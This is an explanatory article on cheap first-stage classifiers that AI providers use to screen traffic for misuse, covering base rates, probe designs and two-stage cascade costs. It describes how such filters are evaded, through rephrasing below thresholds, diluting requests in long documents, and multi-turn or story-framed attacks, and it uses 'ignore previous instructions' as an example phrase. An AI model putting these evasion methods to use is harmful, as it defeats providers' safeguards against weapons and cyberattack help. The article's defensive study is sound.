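# Cheap first-stage classifiers for misuse screening and the calibration of their scores

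## What a first-stage misuse filter does

A first-stage misuse filter is a cheap classifier that an AI provider runs on all of its traffic to decide which conversations a stronger, more expensive classifier should examine. Misuse means using a model for a harm that its provider's policy forbids. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, forbid using their models for help with chemical or biological weapons or with attacks on computer networks. Providers train their models to refuse such requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge that current training methods are not robust enough to rely on alone. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the training, so providers also screen traffic with separate classifiers. Below, the unit of screening is the exchange, meaning the user's request and the model's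 reply so far.

### The cost of examining everything

The simplest arrangement would be to have a strong language model read every exchange, but this is expensive. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that monitoring all interactions with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service. A smaller guard model still adds substantially to the cost. Anthropic's first such system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gives a similar figure of about 25% for guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic then tried a classifier that reads each reply in the context of the request. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), it resisted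 attacks better but cost about 50% more than the earlier system.

Nearly all of the money spent on running a classifier goes to screening harmless traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count only harmless inputs when they estimate this cost, because they assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of production traffic.

In a two-stage misuse filter, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and escalates the ones it flags to a second stage, which is either a more accurate classifier that uses more compute or a human reviewer. The system has not refused anything when it escalates an exchange. OpenAI's first stage, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe it, is a fast topic classifier that determines, for instance, whether the content relates to biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts directly, using the internal activations of the model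 it guards.

### Scores and thresholds

For each exchange the filter produces a score, often a number between 0 and 1. An operator (anyone who sets thresholds, reviews flags or acts on scores) sets a threshold, and the system escalates every exchange that scores above it. Kramár and colleagues write the rule for their classifier roughly like this:

flag the prompt if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

X is the guarded model's internal activations on the prompt, f is the trained classifier, b is a constant, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. Comparing the score with τ discards most of the information in the score. With a threshold of 0.5, exchanges that score 0.51 and 0.99 both go to the second stage.

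Lowering the threshold flags more misuse but also more harmless traffic. Useful thresholds lie between flagging everything, which misses no misuse, and flagging nothing, which raises no false alarms. Choosing among them requires some way of counting both kinds of error.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are misuse. Its filter flags 95 of those 100, along with 5.5% of the harmless exchanges, or about 54,995. These figures are invented, but the 5.5% is realistic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that their first stage escalated about that share of all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial from December 2025.

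| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 95 | 54,995 | 55,090 |
| Not escalated | 5 | 944,905 | 944,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four quantities describe the day:

- The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are misuse: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- Recall is the share of misuse that the filter flags: 95 in 100, or 95%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags: 54,995 in 999,900, or 5.5%.
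- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are misuse: 95 in 55,090, or 0.17%, roughly 1 in 580.

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the 95 caught exchanges as the numerator. Recall divides that number by the number of misuse cases, while precision divides it by the number of flags, which is about 550 times as large.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a probability around, gives the same answer from the rates alone:

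precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

= (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.055 × 0.9999)

= 0.000095 / 0.0550895 ≈ 0.0017

The rule can also be written in odds, which separates the filter's effect from the base rate of misuse in the traffic. Before screening, the odds that an exchange is misuse are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, 0.95 / 0.055, or about 17, which raises them to about 1 to 579. A flagged exchange is therefore much more likely to be misuse than an unscreened one, but still very unlikely to be.

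Computer security researchers faced this problem long before it arose with language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then considers a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day, 20 of which are traces of an intrusion. If the detector raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it never misses an intrusion.

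Axelsson concludes that the false positive rate limits a detector of rare events far more than recall does. The same is true of the invented filter. Raising its recall from 95% to 100% would improve precision from 1 in 580 to about 1 in 550, while halving its false positive rate would improve it to 1 in 290. For half of its flags to be misuse at 95% recall, the filter could raise only 95 false flags a day, a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,500.

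### The same filter on other traffic

As long as the kinds of misuse and harmless traffic stay the same, recall and the false positive rate depend only on the filter and its threshold. Precision also depends on how much of the traffic is misuse. In the table below, the invented filter's recall and false positive rate are fixed, and only the share of misuse in a million exchanges varies.

| Base rate | Misuse flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
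|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the running example) | 95 | 54,995 | 0.17% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 54,450 | 15% |
| 8.1% | 76,950 | 50,545 | 60% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 27,500 | 95% |

The row for 8.1% has a published counterpart in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors that watch AI agents for rogue behaviour. One of its monitors has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, almost exactly the invented filter's rates. In the test set 8.1% of cases are rogue, so by Bayes' rule the monitor's precision is about 60%. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate. That may be true for some agents, but on traffic where 1 exchange in 10,000 is misuse, a monitor with the same error rates would have a precision of 0.17%. A precision figure from a test set therefore applies to a live service only if the base rate is the same in both.

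Accuracy, the share of all exchanges that a classifier labels correctly, is close to useless here because a filter that flagged nothing would label about 99.99% of the invented traffic correctly, while the filter that catches 95 cases of misuse labels about 94.5% correctly. Precision alone can also mislead. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that scores guard models (language models that label content as safe or unsafe), warns that a guard can reach high precision by flagging only a little of the unsafe content. A filter that flagged one exchange a day, correctly, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%.

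Recall means little without the false positive rate at which it was measured. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compares classifiers that reason in text before they answer with classifiers that answer at once. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless content, one safety classifier caught 40.0% of the harmful content without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. A provider that planned to operate at that false positive rate but chose by overall accuracy would have picked the version that misses more harmful content.

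### What each error costs

On its face a precision of 0.17% looks like failure. Whether it is one depends on what happens to an exchange after the flag.

If the invented filter refused everything it flagged, it would turn away almost 55,000 harmless exchanges a day, which no provider would accept. Anthropic's first system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say that this increase and the computing the system required made it less practical to deploy. The invented filter's rate of 5.5% is about fourteen times as large. But the filter only escalates what it flags, so for nearly all of those 55,000 exchanges the user still gets an answer after a second check, which takes some computing time and perhaps adds a short delay. Anthropic compares escalation to passing a request up to a manager, where the older system might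 have declined it.

The second stage has to examine 55,090 exchanges, about an eighteenth of the traffic, which include 95 of the day's 100 cases of misuse. This is worthwhile if each review is cheap enough, but it would not be if people did the reviewing. At one minute per exchange, the day's escalations would take about 918 hours to read, or some 115 people working eight-hour shifts, and a reviewer would open an average of 580 exchanges to find one case of misuse. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would quickly learn to ignore all of them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when few users are attackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector worthless. A second classifier offers a way out because, unlike a human reviewer, it does not tire of false alarms.

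False flags also do more harm when they interrupt the user's work than when they only trigger a second look. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing a broad release of Astra, the first model it had designated as reaching its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, and that this could slow, pause or stop tasks, including long-running ones and ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

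Published systems set the threshold according to how much harm a false flag does, as they should. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for their classifiers by minimising a weighted sum of errors. Flags on ordinary, unrelated traffic carry a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and flags on harmless requests that resemble attacks a weight of 2. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never label an ordinary prompt malicious. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead prioritised catching attacks in the first stage of an early two-stage system. They set its threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks their own testers had written, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go on to the second stage. Both choices are reasonable, since avoiding false flags matters more when a classifier's verdict is final than when a second classifier checks it.

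A miss is different because no later stage can correct it. In the design that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested, the system treats any input that scores below the first threshold as harmless and never sends it to the stronger classifier. The second stage therefore cannot catch the 5 missed exchanges in the example, however good it is. The guarded model might still refuse them, but the provider installed the filter because it could not rely on that.

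Unlike false alarms, misses are also errors that some users try to cause. An attacker can rephrase a request until it scores below the threshold, then reuse that phrasing. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can get the weak classifier to score a prompt as confidently safe has also evaded the strong one. They also caution that results might be worse against attackers who target the classifiers directly, because the attacks in their tests came from people who did not know the detection methods. A filter with 95% recall on a fixed set of examples therefore probably has lower recall against a determined attacker.

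The share of unflagged exchanges that are harmless is also a poor measure of how much misuse the filter misses. Only 5 of the 944,910 unflagged exchanges are misuse, so an unflagged exchange is harmless with a probability above 99.999%, but 99.99% of the traffic was harmless before any screening. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse, because when attacks are rare, the absence of an alert looks reassuring whatever the detector's recall. An operator who wants to know how much the filter misses has to test it on known misuse.

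### Two questions about the score

These calculations depend only on which exchanges crossed the threshold. If the provider halved every score and the threshold, the same 55,090 exchanges would go to the second stage, with the same recall and precision. Is it enough, then, for the filter to escalate the right exchanges, or should its scores also be calibrated, so that roughly 90% of exchanges scored 0.9 are misuse?

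The other question is what the provider should tell reviewers a score means. Scores usually appear on review screens, in logs and in reports to managers. A reviewer who opens a flagged exchange and sees a score of 0.9 will naturally read it as a 90% risk of misuse, even on a service where only 1 flag in 580 is misuse.

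## How cheap classifiers turn an exchange into a score

Most cheap classifiers compute a score in two steps. They add up weighted evidence from the exchange to get a single number, z, which can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Then they apply σ to bring z into the range from 0 to 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a feature, a measurable property of the exchange such as whether a particular word occurs in it. Each w is the weight of one feature, and b is a constant. If the score is a true probability p, z is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 2.3 gives about 0.91, and a z of 6.9 gives about 0.999.

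Naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear probes all have this form. Naive Bayes and logistic regression can use the same features, usually words, but set the weights differently. Linear probes use numbers from inside the guarded model instead of words.

### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes starts from Bayes' rule in odds form. For an exchange with features x₁ to xₙ:

P(misuse | x₁…xₙ) / P(harmless | x₁…xₙ) = [P(misuse) / P(harmless)] × [P(x₁…xₙ | misuse) / P(x₁…xₙ | harmless)]

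The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often this combination of features occurs in misuse than in harmless traffic. Nobody can estimate it directly for whole exchanges, because almost every exchange is a combination of words that has never occurred before. Naive Bayes avoids the problem by assuming that the features are independent within each class. The ratio for the combination is then the product of the ratios for the single features, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

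log-odds of misuse = ln[P(misuse) / P(harmless)] + Σ ln[P(xᵢ | misuse) / P(xᵢ | harmless)]

The first term is the prior, the log-odds before anyone has looked at the exchange. Every feature then adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

Training consists of counting how many misuse examples and how many harmless ones contain each word. Suppose the word "exploit" occurs in 2% of a provider's misuse examples and 0.1% of its harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is 20, so it adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the log-odds. The running example's base rate gives prior log-odds of −9.2, so an exchange that contains "exploit" and no other informative word has log-odds of −6.2, a misuse probability of about 0.2%. Developers add a small constant to every count, because otherwise a word that never occurs in the misuse examples would multiply the odds by zero and cancel all the other evidence.

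Scoring an exchange takes one table lookup and one addition per word, which is almost no compute compared with running a language model. Naive Bayes also works fairly well with few training examples, because it estimates each word's ratio separately. This is useful for misuse screening, where real examples are scarce.

The independence assumption is false for language, however. Words come in phrases, and a topic brings its whole vocabulary with it. Suppose that the three words "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" occur only together, in 5% of misuse and 0.5% of harmless exchanges. The phrase has a likelihood ratio of 10. Since the second and third words always accompany the first, they add no information, and the ratio for all three together is still 10. But naive Bayes looks up each word separately, finds a ratio of 10 each time, and multiplies:

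| | Correct | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Combined likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 |
| Amount added to the log-odds | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Score if half of all exchanges are misuse | 10 / 11 ≈ 0.91 | 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 0.999 |
| Score if 1 exchange in 10,000 is misuse | about 0.001 | about 0.09 |

With equal priors, 1 exchange in 11 is harmless at a score of 0.91, compared with 1 in 1,001 at 0.999, even though the two scores look close. At the running example's base rate, the naive score is about 91 times too high.

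Double counting can also push a score too low. Three words that always appear together, each ten times more common in harmless traffic, would divide the odds by 1,000 instead of 10. Long exchanges contain many overlapping words, some more common in misuse and others in harmless traffic, so naive Bayes scores tend to pile up near 0 and 1 with few in between. An exaggerated score can still fall on the right side of a threshold, so double counting distorts scores more often than it changes decisions.

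### Logistic regression

Logistic regression uses the same formula for z but fits all the weights together. A program starts from arbitrary weights, scores the labelled training examples, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) when an exchange with score p is misuse and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless, so the error is large when misuse scores near 0 or a harmless exchange scores near 1.

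The three-word phrase shows why this helps. With equal priors, 10 of every 11 training exchanges containing the phrase are misuse. If the classifier scores all eleven at 0.999, as naive Bayes would, the average error is 0.63, nearly all of it from the one harmless exchange. A score of 0.91 reduces the average to 0.30, the lowest any single score can achieve. Because the three words always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects z, and fitting moves that sum towards 2.3. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which splits the sum evenly, at about 0.77 per word, whereas naive Bayes gives each word the full 2.3.

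Joint fitting reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it, because each word still has one weight, whatever words surround it. If "instructions" also appears alone in recipes and furniture manuals, its weight has to be a compromise, and the classifier will overstate the evidence in some exchanges and understate it in others. Developers can add word pairs as features to capture some combinations. Joint fitting takes longer than the counting used to train naive Bayes, but scoring an exchange takes no more compute.

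### Tests of word-based classifiers

Few published tests from 2025 and 2026 apply word-based classifiers to misuse prompts, and most of those use them as a baseline for more complex methods. In the most relevant one, *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short word sequences. The malicious prompts came from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions and factual questions. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs of collections. Linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models scored above 98% on the same task.

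Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each test used new prompts from the same two collections as the training data. Requests for bombs and malware differ from trivia questions in vocabulary and phrasing, so a classifier can separate the two collections without detecting harm. Wang and colleagues did not report results for naive Bayes on collections it was not trained on.

Other recent results concern neighbouring tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), logistic regression on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak datasets. AUROC measures ranking: it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the result to distinctive vocabulary, such as slurs and stock attack phrases. With 500 training examples instead of about 5,000, the AUROC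 for toxicity fell from 0.90 to 0.84. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses the same kind of classifier as a lower bound on how much an attack's wording alone reveals, because word counts capture repeated jailbreak phrases but not their meaning in context.

The weights of a word-based classifier are easy to inspect, and they do not always correspond to harm. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examines a detector of successful jailbreaks in a model's replies. The words with the largest weights were typical of tutorials on any subject. Such a detector will tend to miss harmful content written as a story and to flag harmless step-by-step advice.

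*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports the most detailed test. It covers prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions, which only partly overlaps with misuse. The paper's logistic regression on words and word pairs did well on new examples of the kind it had trained on. Its false positive rate was 5.1%, close to the invented filter's 5.5%, and its F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.966. Together these imply a recall of about 98%.

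Shire and Kim then ran the classifier on 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or the behaviour of AI models, and it flagged 40.9% of them. At every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the classifier still flagged at least 24% of the security-related prompts from public collections. A list of hand-written keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the injections in the ordinary test, yet flagged 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts.

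People who defend computer systems use much the same words as people who attack them, so a classifier that counts words will confuse the two. Shire and Kim also trained DeBERTa, a small neural language model that takes word order and context into account, and it still flagged 38% of the same harmless prompts.

### Linear probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which depend on the text before that token. The word "kill" can have different activations in a question about a frozen computer program and in a threat against a person, while a word counter represents it the same way in both.

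A linear probe is in effect a logistic regression with activations in place of word counts. To train one, a developer runs labelled exchanges through the guarded model, records the activations at one or more layers, and fits a weight for each position in the list. For a token t with activations hₜ, the probe computes

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

where w · hₜ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. An exchange may contain thousands of tokens, so the developer also has to decide how to combine their values into one score.

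The simplest way is to average them over all T tokens:

z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T) / T

Averaging works well on short prompts but dilutes a harmful passage in a long one. Suppose harmful tokens have a value of +4 and harmless ones −2. A harmful request of 50 tokens on its own averages +4, which gives a score of 0.98. A 10,000-token document that contains the same request but is otherwise harmless averages −1.97, which gives a score of 0.12. An attacker could hide the request by pasting in a lot of harmless text.

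Cunningham, Peng and colleagues addressed this with an exponential moving average. The probe updates a running value m at each token and takes the highest value it reaches:

mₜ = α × zₜ + (1 − α) × mₜ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0

z = the largest mₜ

They set α to 0.5, so that the current token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, the one before that for an eighth, and so on. In the 10,000-token document, m settles near −2 in the harmless text and rises to 1.0, 2.5 and 3.25 over the first three harmful tokens. By the end of the request it is almost 4, and the score is 0.98 again, however long the document is. The weights are those of the averaging probe, so the change needs no new training. (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues apply σ to each token's value before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues average the raw values, as here.)

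Taking a maximum gives harmless text many more chances to cause a false alarm. With α at 0.5, three adjacent tokens with a value of +4 raise m from −2 to 3.25, which gives a score of 0.96. A run like that is quite likely to occur somewhere in a codebase of several hundred thousand tokens.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training to make such runs rarer. Their probe trains on averages over 16 consecutive tokens, so one stray token has little effect. Their second change addresses a problem with labels that apply to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared passage towards 0.5. They therefore give the most weight to the positions where the probe's value is highest. The probe can then give the opening a low score without penalty, but it is still penalised for any high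 value in a harmless exchange. In their tests each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. At run time they switch to the moving average, because the system then has to store only one number between tokens.

### The cost of a probe

The guarded model has to compute its activations anyway in order to reply, so the only extra cost of a probe is the weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate this cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using figures of 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

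2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier has to process the text from scratch. At two operations per parameter, Gemma 3 4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token. The probe needs roughly 21,000 times fewer. Even if the true numbers of layers and activations were both twice as large as assumed, it would still need over 5,000 times fewer operations.

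The saving requires access to the model's internals. A company that uses someone else's model through an interface that returns only text cannot run a probe on it, but it can run a word-based classifier. A provider that replaces its model normally has to fit the probe again because the new model's activations will differ.

Training on long contexts can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the chips' memory.

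### How much misuse probes catch on their own

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, all trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get a harmful response from a model in earlier testing. The comparison covered false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range that matters for a live service.

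The moving-average probe performed better than a separate classifier that uses about 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one that uses about 9%. The averaging probe, which has the same weights, did worse than the smallest classifier in the study, which uses about 0.6%. Changing how the probe combines its token values therefore made more difference here than tripling the size of a separate classifier.

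Two other designs that reuse the guarded model's computation performed at least as well. One appends a question to the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and runs a probe on the final token. It matched the moving-average probe but uses about 3% of the guarded model's compute, because the model has to process the question. The other retrains only the model's last layer as a classifier, and it performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% of the guarded model's compute. The compute figures are illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the true architecture confidential. The study covered only prompts, so it does not show how well these methods detect harm that first appears in a reply.

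#### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that, at a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the target cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. At those rates, the probe would flag 43 of the 100 cases of misuse in the running example, along with 9,999 harmless exchanges.

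The probe was trained to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. These include requests for help with an attack, but also a patient's question about a dangerous symptom. The training data was entirely synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote user messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. McKenzie and colleagues dropped ambiguous examples and used a word-based classifier to find and remove examples whose labels could be guessed from single words.

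The researchers tested the probe on about 6,500 examples from six existing datasets, which included chatbot conversations, medical notes, mental-health text and attempts to provoke harmful replies. They again used GPT-4o to label the examples and discarded those it marked as ambiguous. They balanced every set so that half of the examples were high-stakes. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on that balance, but discarding the ambiguous cases probably makes both look better than they would on live traffic. Another weakness is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's way of labelling high stakes. Human annotators who checked the labels mostly agreed with them.

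The probe's average AUROC across the test sets was above 0.91, despite its low recall at a 1% false-positive rate. This is possible because AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that would flag too much harmless traffic to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that a probe should not act alone where false alarms affect users, though it may be good enough to select cases for further analysis. The probe uses activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, and they estimate that it needs about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors that perform similarly.

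Even after the researchers removed the easy examples from the training data, single words could still cause the probe to make errors. It classified a question about leaving by an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could cause the opposite error.

#### Attacks in long contexts

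Kramár and colleagues measured the dilution problem for requests to help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that combine a request with large amounts of code. The harmless versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives some of their results. Test error is the same weighted sum that they minimise to set thresholds, which weights false flags on ordinary traffic most heavily.

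| Classifier | Long-context attacks missed | Ordinary long-context traffic flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long contexts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
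| Rolling attention probe, MultiMax scoring | 1.7% | 1.9% | 22.0% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe missed 99% of long-context attacks. The moving average caught almost all of them but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long-context traffic. Its test error is higher only because false flags are weighted so heavily. A provider whose first stage only escalates prompts to a second stage might well prefer the moving average, since the extra screening is a smaller problem than missing nearly every attack.

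An attention probe takes a weighted average in which the weights depend on the activations, so informative tokens can count for more. It still failed to pick out a short request among hundreds of thousands of other tokens. The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, so it is no longer strictly linear. It then computes weighted averages within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3.0% of long-context attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long-context traffic, although it was trained only on short prompts. A variant, MultiMax scoring, takes the highest single-token value instead of the highest window average. Results for single-token maxima were erratic, and one probe of this type flagged 82% of ordinary long-context traffic.

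The newer designs thus largely fixed the failure on long contexts, but they helped much less with other kinds of attack. The rolling attention probe still missed 26% of attacks that develop over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as a classifier, missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also has the lowest test error in the table. The rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring has an error of 2.50%, which is higher than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and lower only than the 3.71% of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless write that this probe "outperforms all LLMs". Elsewhere they describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro at a fraction of the cost, which fits the figures better, especially as the margins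 of error are wide.

#### Why the results differ so much

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a far better result than either of these studies did. They tested a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 exchanges in which human attackers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe outperformed the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

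Part of the gap between this figure and the 43% recall of McKenzie and colleagues comes from differences in the harmless text used in each test. Few ordinary chatbot conversations resemble a request for help with a nerve agent, so a low threshold raises few false alarms on them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers on harmless scientific requests. They also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, which they acknowledge may understate how many attacks succeed.

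Training data probably explains much of the rest. Wang and colleagues trained probes on a single collection of malicious prompts, with at most 500 examples, and tested them on others. Accuracy on the original collection was close to 100%, but the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

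To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of the altered prompts as malicious. When the researchers also rephrased the sentences, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently relied on the form of the request. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the same language models answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so they could make the distinction that the probes missed.

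These were small probes trained on narrow data, and their results do not carry over directly to a probe trained on 70,000 varied prompts. Broader training also has limits. When Shire and Kim added harmless look-alikes to the training data for their neural detectors, false flags nearly disappeared on look-alikes they had written themselves but remained common on similar prompts from public collections. A provider therefore needs to measure recall and false positives on its own traffic. Labelled examples from that traffic are also useful for training. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the same kind of data as the test set improved their probe significantly.

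## Passing flagged exchanges to a stronger classifier

The hypothetical filter flags nearly 55,000 harmless exchanges a day, so it needs a second stage that can clear almost all of them. In the systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described, the second stage is a language model trained or prompted to judge whether content is harmful. Computer scientists call a chain of classifiers like this a cascade. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first step that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of candidates and left the uncertain ones for closer analysis.

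### The cost of two stages

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade like this:

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ is the cost of the first stage, which runs on everything. C₂ is the cost of the second stage, and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage escalates. Their illustrative figures, as percentages of the cost of the guarded model, are 0.1% for a moving-average probe and 25% for a large separate classifier. If the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total is

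0.1% + 0.055 × 25% ≈ 1.5%

Running the large classifier on all traffic would add 25% to compute, about seventeen times the 1.5% added by the two-stage setup. The 1.5% is an example, not a measurement, because it combines illustrative compute figures with the share of traffic escalated in a later system. Anthropic estimates that the later system adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which is close to the example.

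The table applies the formula to other pairs of classifiers from the same study, with 5.5% of traffic escalated each time.

| First stage | C₁ | C₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (large classifier reads everything) | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Medium-sized separate classifier | 9% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Small separate classifier | 2% | 25% | 3.4% |
| Probe | 0.1% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Probe, with a second stage as large as the guarded model | 0.1% | 100% | 5.6% |

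When the first stage is a probe, the second stage accounts for over 90% of the total compute. Halving the share of exchanges that are escalated would therefore cut the total almost in half, while making the probe more efficient would save very little.

When the first stage is itself a language model, it can account for most of the system's cost. Anthropic built such a system before it turned to probes, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage makes up 77% of it, which matches the share they report. Even if the first stage had escalated nothing, the system would still have cost about a third as much as running the second stage on everything.

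A more accurate first stage can be the worse choice if it leaves too little of the screening budget for the second. Suppose a provider will spend at most 5% of the guarded model's cost on screening and wants a second stage as large as the guarded model. A probe that costs 0.1% leaves enough to escalate 4.9% of traffic. Retraining the model's last layer as a classifier is more accurate, but at an illustrative cost of 4.25%, it leaves enough to escalate only 0.75%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the retrained layer generally did better as a first stage, but that the moving-average probe did best when the whole system had to cost less than 5%. With either one, they cut the cost of screening more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

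### Precision after the second stage

Suppose the second stage in the running example flags 90 of the 95 misuse exchanges that reach it and 410 of the 54,995 harmless ones.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Escalated by the first stage | 95 | 54,995 | 0.17% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 90 | 410 | 18% |

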